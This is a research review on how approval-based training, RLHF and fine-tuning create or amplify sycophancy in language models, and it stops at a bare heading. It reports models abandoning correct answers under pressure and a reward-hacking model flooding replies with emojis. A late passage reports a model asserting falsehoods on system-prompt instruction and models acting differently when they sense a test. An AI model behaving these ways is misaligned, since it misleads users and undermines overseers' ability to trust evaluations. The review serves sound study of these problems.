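The evidence that training on real users' approval changes a model's tone is strong, because Meta changed only the weight given to heart reactions and tested the results on millions of prompts. The evidence from real users on sycophancy consists of one product failure, which had several causes, and ratings data that also link approval to sycophancy. All the large effects on factual accuracy were found with simulated raters who had no access to the truth.

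Meta's work on another product gives limited evidence about accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The seventh version scored 79.5% on MMLU, the exam benchmark, while the Llama model used for comparison scored 83.6%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50.5% and 68.0%. But the seventh version came before the public launch, and the labelers who ranked its replies were told to choose the more engaging one. If the rankings lowered the scores, the cause was those instructions rather than feedback from ordinary users, and any narrow fine-tuning might have had a similar effect.

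### The case for approval data

Companies still collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings despite these problems, partly because the ratings come from the people the model is meant to serve. A labeler can judge whether a reply to a lonely person meets a guideline, but has less idea whether it helped. Han and colleagues argue that labelers' priorities may differ from users', and their reward model predicted very well how the public would react to new versions of a model.

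Ratings are also practically free, since users aren't paid to leave them, and they cover the questions users actually ask. A company can collect them continuously, while labelers have to work through each new batch. Although heart reactions were rare, Meta had 100,000 conversations with one to train on.

The best argument for user feedback is that users run into failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. After the GPT-4o release, user feedback helped the company recognize its mistake within two days, even though a small user test before the release had missed it.

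Live conversations can reveal gaps in labelers' judgments too. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbot often answered in English when people wrote to it in Hindi. Part of the cause was the reward model trained on labelers' preferences, which favored English replies. The researchers gathered failures from live conversations and collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias. On a difficult test set, the rate of wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%. (They found the failures in the conversations themselves, so ratings can't take all the credit.)

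Approval data is much safer as a guide to what people should review than as a direct measure of quality, because ratings can help find problems even when some are wrong about the facts. If a user gives a true answer a thumbs-down, reviewing it wastes someone's time, but using that rating as a training reward pushes the model away from the truth.

### What companies have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

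In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta used user signals more cautiously than in its experiment with hearts, although its stated goal was to increase engagement. The researchers trained models to predict thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts, written feedback and whether the user would keep chatting. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they based the main reward on trained labelers' preferences. They used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting, and only to help select examples for supervised training. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

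The researchers also had to limit how far they optimized for labelers' preferences. The twelfth version of the chat model won more than 70% of comparisons scored by a reward model, but actual user engagement fell, and its replies were full of emojis. They have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of writing replies people like, and they aim for about 60%.

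## Does approval training create sycophancy or amplify it?

Williams and colleagues found that simulated users who reward agreement can make a model much more agreeable. But their starting model had already gone through several kinds of training, so the experiment can't show where the tendency began. If models pick up sycophancy before anyone rates their answers, better ratings would solve only part of the problem.

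### How training multiplies a small advantage

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out a theory of amplification. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, and count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and so harder training. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse.)

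Suppose a user believes that Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1911. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time and otherwise says 1903. The reward is 0.8 for agreeing and 0.6 for the true answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{(0.8-0.6)/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 22:7, so the model now agrees 76% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
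|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 36% |

A model that never agreed at the start would stay at 0% in every row. In this theory, training on a reward can amplify sycophancy but can't create it. Real training doesn't follow the theory exactly, because adjusting a model's parameters for one prompt also changes its answers to others.

The general theorem covers any set of answers and rewards. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

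$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big) \;=\; \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, $p$ is that model's probability of agreeing, and $Z$ is the rescaling constant. The terms $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and other answers, respectively. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost always gives the true answer whatever the user believes, so training has little to amplify.

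With light training, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With harder training, the few best-rewarded answers can outweigh the average. Suppose the true answer always earns 0.6, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, earn 1.0. Agreeing answers average only 0.55. Under light training ($\beta = 1$), agreement falls from 30% to 29%. Under harder training ($\beta = 0.1$), it rises from 30% to 71%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are charming ones. A company could therefore see sycophancy fall in a lightly trained version, then increase it by training harder on the same reward.

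### From labelers' choices to the reward

A second result traces the reward back to the people who compared answers. It concerns pairs in which one answer, $y_1$, endorses the false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. Let $P$ be the probability that labelers prefer $y_1$. The measure of their bias is the average log-odds over such pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

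When the standard pairwise model describes labelers' choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the learned reward favors agreement on average if and only if $B$ is positive. When the fit is imperfect, a positive $B$ still has this effect if it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

In the Curie example, a reward gap of 0.2 means that labelers prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. That preference is small enough to miss in a few hundred comparisons, but it raised agreement from 30% to 76%.

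Because $B$ averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if labelers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, then $B$ is about −0.09 and the average reward favors correction.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The replies came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so the 30–40% figure could be different for replies given without such instructions.

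### A penalty for agreeing

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

For the Curie question this is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. Both answers then have a reward of 0.6, and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method gives the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learns from the reward about everything else.

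The paper doesn't test the penalty in training, though it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among finished answers. Applying the penalty requires a detector that distinguishes endorsement from politeness, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer also needs to know which users' beliefs are false, which is much of what makes labeling hard. And the penalty only keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level, so it would do little for a model already very sycophantic before preference training.

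### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Evidence that models are sycophantic before preference training goes back several years. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, according to the literature review in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's large pretrained PaLM models, and instruction tuning (SFT on examples of following instructions) increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models that year, they showed little or no sycophancy.

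*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three small open models through every stage of training: OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. All three have public checkpoints and training recipes. The paper measures how often a model abandons a right answer after a rebuttal (regressive sycophancy), how often it sides with the user's opinion (50% is neutral), and how often it validates the user or avoids direct guidance when asked for advice (social sycophancy).

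| Sycophancy measured | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressive | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
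| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every score was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A different stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, produced one of the largest later increases, raising OLMo 3's opinion score from 81.8% to 93.5%.

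These results are hard to reconcile with the view of most experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues, that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. But the 92% figure makes the contribution of preference training look smaller than it was. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, which rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. In terms of odds, which is how the theory describes the effect of training, agreement became about 2.1 times as likely relative to disagreement. SFT had multiplied the odds by about 2.2. So in this case the two stages contributed about equally, and the second looks smaller only because the score was already near its ceiling. (Average scores across many prompts follow the theory's odds formula only roughly.)

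After SFT, all three models showed more opinion and social sycophancy than their pretrained versions but less regressive sycophancy. SmolLM3, however, had an extra stage of reasoning training before SFT, which cut regressive sycophancy to 24.5% and raised opinion sycophancy to 96.1%. SFT then partly reversed both changes, raising regressive sycophancy to 53.4% and lowering opinion sycophancy to 91.8%.

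Regressive sycophancy fell overall, but the change differed by subject. On mathematics problems, every model abandoned right answers less often after SFT than its pretrained version did, with Tülu 3's rate falling from 54.6% to 27.6%. On medical questions, every model abandoned them more often, and Tülu 3's rate rose from 61.2% to 79.6%. Preference training then lowered the medical rate in all three model families. The researchers don't explain the difference between subjects. Training on worked solutions may teach a model to redo a calculation when someone objects, whereas it can't recalculate a medical claim it has memorized.

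### Sycophancy in the training data

To look for the cause, the researchers searched the training data for a pattern they associated with sycophancy. They took 450 questions in which a user describes their background and opinions, and gave the model each question once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the answer that didn't. The average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases gave them a direction, $\hat v$. They then ran samples of the training data through the model and scored each example as

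$$s = (\bar a - \mu)\cdot \hat v,$$

where $\bar a$ is the example's average activation and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data sampled.

SFT and preference examples had similar scores in SmolLM3. Preference examples scored slightly higher in OLMo 3, and SFT examples scored slightly higher in Tülu 3. But SFT used about 43 times as many examples in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

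The researchers acknowledge that this isn't causal proof. They tested whether adding the direction to a model's activations changed its behavior. On 20 prompts that sought agreement, the average sycophancy score (out of 100, from a model judge) rose from 23 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3. The direction can therefore affect behavior in two of the models, but this doesn't show that high-scoring training examples taught the models to be sycophantic.

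Some high-scoring examples make this doubtful. OLMo 3's top dataset includes a problem about a farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report, and Tülu 3's includes one about the cost of taking three children to a swimming pool. Neither answer flatters anyone. High-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may reflect a friendly tone as well as deference. Testing causation would require removing the suspect datasets, retraining, and checking whether sycophancy fell.

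Comparing the two stages by volume also overlooks that preference training depends on the difference between the better and the worse answer. This difference is what matters for amplification, and in all three families the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. A small dataset that consistently favors agreement could change a model more than a large one that merely sounds friendly.

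### A suggestion in the question and an objection to the answer

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In one setting, someone's claim about the answer appeared before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

They separated a claim's influence from the model's confidence. For an answer $\hat a$ and a suggested alternative $x$, the model's lead is

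$$\text{lead} = \log p(\hat a) - \log p(x),$$

and the "push" of a claim is the amount by which it reduces the lead. The answer changes to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a model gives 1903 a probability of 0.8 and 1911 a probability of 0.1, its lead is 2.1, and a push of 2.5 changes its answer. If it gives them 0.97 and 0.01, its lead is 4.6, and the same push leaves its answer alone. The second model looks less sycophantic although the claim moved it just as far. A larger lead would also protect a wrong answer from a good correction.

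Post-training increased the models' typical leads two- to twentyfold, mostly with little gain in accuracy. A model may therefore rarely change its answers because it is overconfident.

Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the question. Pretrained models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and they ranked other sources and wordings much as the models later trained from them did. The direction of ten such comparisons matched in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect isn't social, since just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor.

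The results were different when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training abandoned right answers more often than its pretrained version, at every level of confidence. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT version abandoned right answers most often and preference training reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 each stage made it worse.

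Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is" and gave a wrong option, trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Putting the same sentence before the question changed only 12–52% of answers. Most of these models gave up the answers they were most confident in almost as readily as those they were least confident in. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose instruction-tuned version mostly kept its answer when it was confident, so post-training doesn't have to make models abandon confident answers.

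These results seem to contradict the table above, where pretrained models often abandon right answers and do so less after SFT. But the rebuttals in *Don't Blame The Preferences* push toward a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and half of them appear before the question. Its prompts for pretrained models also end with "Revised Answer:", which strongly implies that the answer should change. Both studies include Llama 3.1, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3. Yao and colleagues found that it rarely changed its answer when the user simply objected, but switched about half the time when the user named an alternative, not far from the 59.0% in the table.

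The two studies agree fairly well about the effects of preference training. Both found that it made Tülu 3 less likely to give way to users and an OLMo model more likely to, though they tested different versions of OLMo. They disagree more about the effects of earlier training stages, and much of that disagreement depends on which kind of sycophancy they measure. Yao and colleagues looked only at the answer letter a model chose, and their conversations stopped after the user's second message, so longer arguments could turn out differently.

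### What people prefer when they compare answers

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade answers in three public preference datasets on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging what the user said to explicitly validating it. Chatbot Arena has votes from members of the public who compare models online. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has choices by crowdworkers who judged each request as if it were their own. Community Alignment has choices by annotators in five countries.

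| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. On true factual claims in Chatbot Arena, for example, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 14.2 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. Rewarding agreement with true claims doesn't reward sycophancy, although a model might learn the simpler lesson that agreement is rewarded.

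One exception was when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. The gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The real users in Chatbot Arena were thus the most likely to favor agreement where it is usually a mistake. However, the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who gave the feedback.

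A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Leaving out ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the Curie example, 55% was enough to make sycophancy the usual response. The comparison is loose, since the 59% includes true claims and agreeable answers may be better in other ways. Still, a small gap in the data is little reassurance that a model trained heavily on it won't be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these preferences.

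They did train Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on scores from a model judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude write one grading rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

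After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. The first kind produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the gap varied. This directly demonstrates modest amplification, even though no person approved or disapproved of anything during the training. Developers who replace human raters with a model judge can reintroduce the same problem through the rubric.

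The largest effect in the study came without any training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect. Comparing a model before and after approval training would miss this effect unless the test included the kind of personal information that a deployed chatbot remembers.

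### Warmer answers without any approval signal

SFT can increase sycophancy even if the examples contain nothing false. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then used SFT, with no ratings or reward, to train five models on the rewritten replies. The five included GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

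On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, so the warmer models were also more sycophantic, but most of the increase in errors didn't depend on the user having a belief to agree with. When the user mentioned feeling sad without stating a wrong belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

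Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Three of the models were trained the same way on cold, concise rewrites, and their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the cold replies were made by rewriting the warm ones to remove the warmth. Any factual mistakes that GPT-4o introduced in the first rewrite should therefore have ended up in both sets, so they can't easily explain the difference. But the instructions for the warm rewrites also told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, and the models may have extended that to users' beliefs.

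The warmer models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

This suggests that training on approval could reduce accuracy even if users never approve of a false statement. In Meta's experiment, training on heart reactions made the chatbot much warmer, and that warmth may have caused errors that nobody measured.

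The result also matters for SFT on corrections. If a labeler fixes a date and adds a few comforting words, the model learns the comforting tone along with the date, and learning that tone may make it less accurate on other questions.

However, the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy can arise without any influence from approval, because all five models had already gone through instruction tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. If so, the warm examples would have strengthened a tendency the models had learned from approval.

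### Whose preferences the models learned

The same difficulty affects the studies of training stages. Many of the SFT examples in the three open recipes came from more advanced models that had gone through preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that SFT could therefore pass on sycophancy that human approval had created in another model. This objection applies less to pretrained models, which already deferred to claims in the question.

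None of these studies trained one model on users' ratings and another on labelers' ratings of the same answers. The preference stages in *Don't Blame The Preferences* used existing preference pairs, and the paper didn't test whether the source of those judgments mattered. SmolLM3's preference data was also a version of Tülu 3's, so the three model families provide fewer than three independent tests. If few of the judgments came from people rating answers to their own questions, the small effect of preference training in these models is weak evidence about the effect of training on thumbs-up ratings, like those OpenAI used as an added reward before the GPT-4o episode.

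Both accounts can therefore be right. Pretraining and SFT would set how often a model initially agrees with false beliefs, and approval training would multiply the odds of agreement. If SFT raised agreement on the Curie question from 10% to 30%, a reward that slightly favored agreement could then raise it to 76%. With careful labelers, the reward might favor the correction instead, and the same training would reduce sycophancy, as preference training did on some scores in the open models.

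Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent labeler may not hold it. Users who leave a thumbs-up are always judging replies to their own messages. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the overall preference for agreement was no stronger there than among Anthropic's crowdworkers. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would collect ratings of the same answers from the people who asked the questions and from people who didn't, train a model on each set, and compare how often the two models endorse false beliefs.

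## Can corrected answers train sycophancy out of a model?

Training a model on corrected conversations can teach it to give way when someone objects, as well as teaching it the correct answer. This is a problem when the training is meant to fix a model that already gives way too easily.

### What an apology teaches

Suppose a company logs a conversation in which a user asks when Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize, and the model says 1911. The user replies, "No, that's wrong." The model apologizes, says the user is right, and changes its answer to 1903. The objection was valid and the final answer is true, so this looks like a good correction to train on.

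SFT on that last message teaches the model to produce it after a question, an answer and an objection. Only the year depends on facts about Curie. Most of the tokens are the apology, which the model can predict from the objection alone. Next time, the model may correctly say 1903 and the user may make the same flat objection. If the model has learned to open with "I'm sorry, you're right", it concedes before it reaches the date and is then likely to give a different year.

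The way developers choose conversations can make this worse. If they keep only the conversations that end in a better answer, every objection in the data is valid and an apology always follows. Let $v$ be the share of objections in the data that are valid, and suppose the model concedes to those and holds firm against the rest. A model that ignores the facts and learns only how often it should concede can get its average loss on that choice down to

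$$H(v) = -v\log v - (1-v)\log(1-v).$$

A model that checks the facts can reduce the loss to zero, so checking can lower the loss by at most $H(v)$. That reduction is 0.69 if half the objections are valid, 0.33 if 90% are, and zero if all are. Training only on valid corrections therefore gives the model no incentive to distinguish valid objections from invalid ones.

A developer who only wants to teach the date can leave out the objection and replace the model's first reply with the corrected answer. Data meant to teach the model how to handle objections must include some objections that are wrong.

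### Opinions that carry no information

Wei, Huang and colleagues made an early attempt in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They built training examples in which the right answer depended only on whether a claim was true, regardless of the user's opinion of it. To do this, they turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". An invented professor, with a random name, age and university, then agreed or disagreed with the claim and asked for the model's view.

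The researchers fine-tuned four of Google's Flan-PaLM models on these examples, mixed with ordinary instruction data. This took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. They then ran two tests on subjects that the new examples didn't cover.

The first test used opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answer. The trained models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before. The second test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these when the user expressed no view, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterward, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them either way, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with every false sum.

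The method worked reliably only after the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge. They asked each model about 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and dropped the ones it got wrong. If a model has no idea whether a claim is true, the right answer looks random to it, sometimes matching the user's opinion and sometimes not. It may then learn to answer at random whenever a user states a view. Without the filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums, and with it the same model was almost perfect. Wei and colleagues suspect that the smallest model had passed many of the filter's questions by luck, so the filter did little for it. (Facts unknown to the model also caused trouble in the earlier experiments on factual accuracy.)

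These examples teach a model to ignore the user's opinion, which is safe only if the opinion carries no information. Real users are often right. Suppose a model gives 1911 a probability of 60% and 1903 a probability of 40%, and the user says 1903. If users who choose between two dates are right four times out of five, the odds on 1903 become

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 2.7,$$

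or about 73%, and the model should change its answer. If the model is 97% sure of 1903 and the user says 1911, the same calculation leaves 1911 at 11%, and it should hold firm. A model that had fully learned the lesson of the synthetic data would keep its answer in both cases. Wei and colleagues didn't test how their models responded to users who were right when the model was wrong.

### Learning to resist and to accept

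Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, so the conversation branched into a tree up to four turns deep. Some replies tried to persuade by logic, emotion or a show of authority. For others, the model was instructed to be accepting or resistant.

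Each reply $y$ got a point if it contained the right answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y'),$$

where $c(y)$ is the set of direct responses to $y$. A reply that just says "I disagree" earns nothing for itself, but it scores 2 if it leads to two correct replies. When two replies to the same message had different scores and contained different answers, the better one and the worse one became a preference pair. Training consisted of SFT on the better replies, followed by DPO on the pairs.

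The researchers trained one version only on pairs that favored accepting a correct answer, another only on pairs that favored resisting a wrong one, and a third on equal numbers of both. All the pairs came from the same small models and the same trivia answer key. The form, source and checking of the feedback were therefore the same for all three versions, and only the behavior it favored differed. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-70B.

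| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a valid correction | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

The resist-only model accepted fewer than one in seven valid corrections, and its accuracy was poor even before anyone questioned it. In some training runs it had learned to refuse to answer, which also explains why it kept fewer right answers than the untrained model. A developer who looked only at the misinformation results, or at how far accuracy fell after "Are you sure?", would miss these failures and rate the model a success. Balanced training improved both of the table's columns on handling corrections.

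The two smaller models show the trade-off more clearly. Resist-only training raised the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B kept from 27.1% to 54.7%, but cut the share of valid corrections it accepted from 59.2% to 19.4%. With balanced training, it kept 61.7% of its right answers and accepted 60.2% of valid corrections. For Mistral-7B, balanced training raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 53.0%, while the share of valid corrections accepted fell slightly, from 65.6% to 59.2%.

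Half of the test cases involved a wrong challenge to a right answer and half a right challenge to a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would therefore score 50%, as would one that always accepted the challenge. Before the training, both models scored below this, with Mistral-7B at 45.4% and Llama-3.1-8B at 43.2%.

In one sample debate, the model had correctly answered that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and its opponent insisted on 1998. The accept-only version apologized for an answer that was "partially correct but also partially outdated". In another, the model had wrongly answered that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When its opponent pointed out that Martin Peters also scored, the resist-only version replied that the Peters goal was an own goal by a German player. The balanced version accepted the correction and thanked its opponent.

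Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference, which is encouraging because human labelers are easily swayed by a confident tone. But the results also suggest that the model was mostly comparing how plausible it found the two answers. That works when it partly knows the fact. If it has never learned the fact, a true correction may look no more plausible than an invented one, and the model would need to weigh the evidence the user offers. These tests didn't vary the quality of that evidence.

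The opponents were also other models, and the questions all had short answers that a program could check. The training still carried over from trivia to misinformation on other question sets. It also helped when the 70B model debated a weaker partner, whose wrong answers had often lowered its accuracy. Average accuracy after those debates rose from 71.7% to about 74% and depended much less on which model answered first.

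### Sycophancy scores in commercial training

OpenAI says that changing a system prompt, as it did during the GPT-4o episode, has less effect than changing the training. It trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored how sycophantic each of the model's responses was in conversations that resembled real use, then used those scores as a reward signal.

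On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better). GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live result is stronger evidence because OpenAI sampled responses at random rather than writing prompts to provoke sycophancy.

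This training used scores rather than corrected answers. Scores can apparently train a model against sycophancy if they measure sycophancy instead of how pleased the user is, which counts against the idea that only corrections can fix the problem. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, since GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. And if the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, neither would reflect any flattery that the grader failed to recognize.

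Factual accuracy also improved. On prompts like those in ChatGPT, the share of claims that were false was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained against hallucination separately, so this improvement can't be credited to the sycophancy reward. But the fall in sycophancy didn't come at the expense of overall accuracy. OpenAI's sycophancy tests don't cover whether the model still accepts a valid correction.

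Anthropic has also reported improvements, though not steady ones. Its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was also the best Claude model tested so far on MASK, a benchmark for sycophantic dishonesty, according to the summary in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*.

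However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model released that September, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts telling it to assert something it knew was false when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Sycophancy usually means deference to the user, and this is deference to the developer who writes the system prompt, but in both cases the model says what someone wants instead of what it knows.

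Sycophancy can also vary widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behavior in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few questions in these subjects have answers that anyone can look up, so there are few opportunities for the sort of factual correction that Wei and colleagues used.

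Test scores are also harder to trust for newer models, which often recognize when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites an automated audit from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether this made the behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Live measurements like OpenAI's are less exposed to this problem.

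### Whether the training carries over

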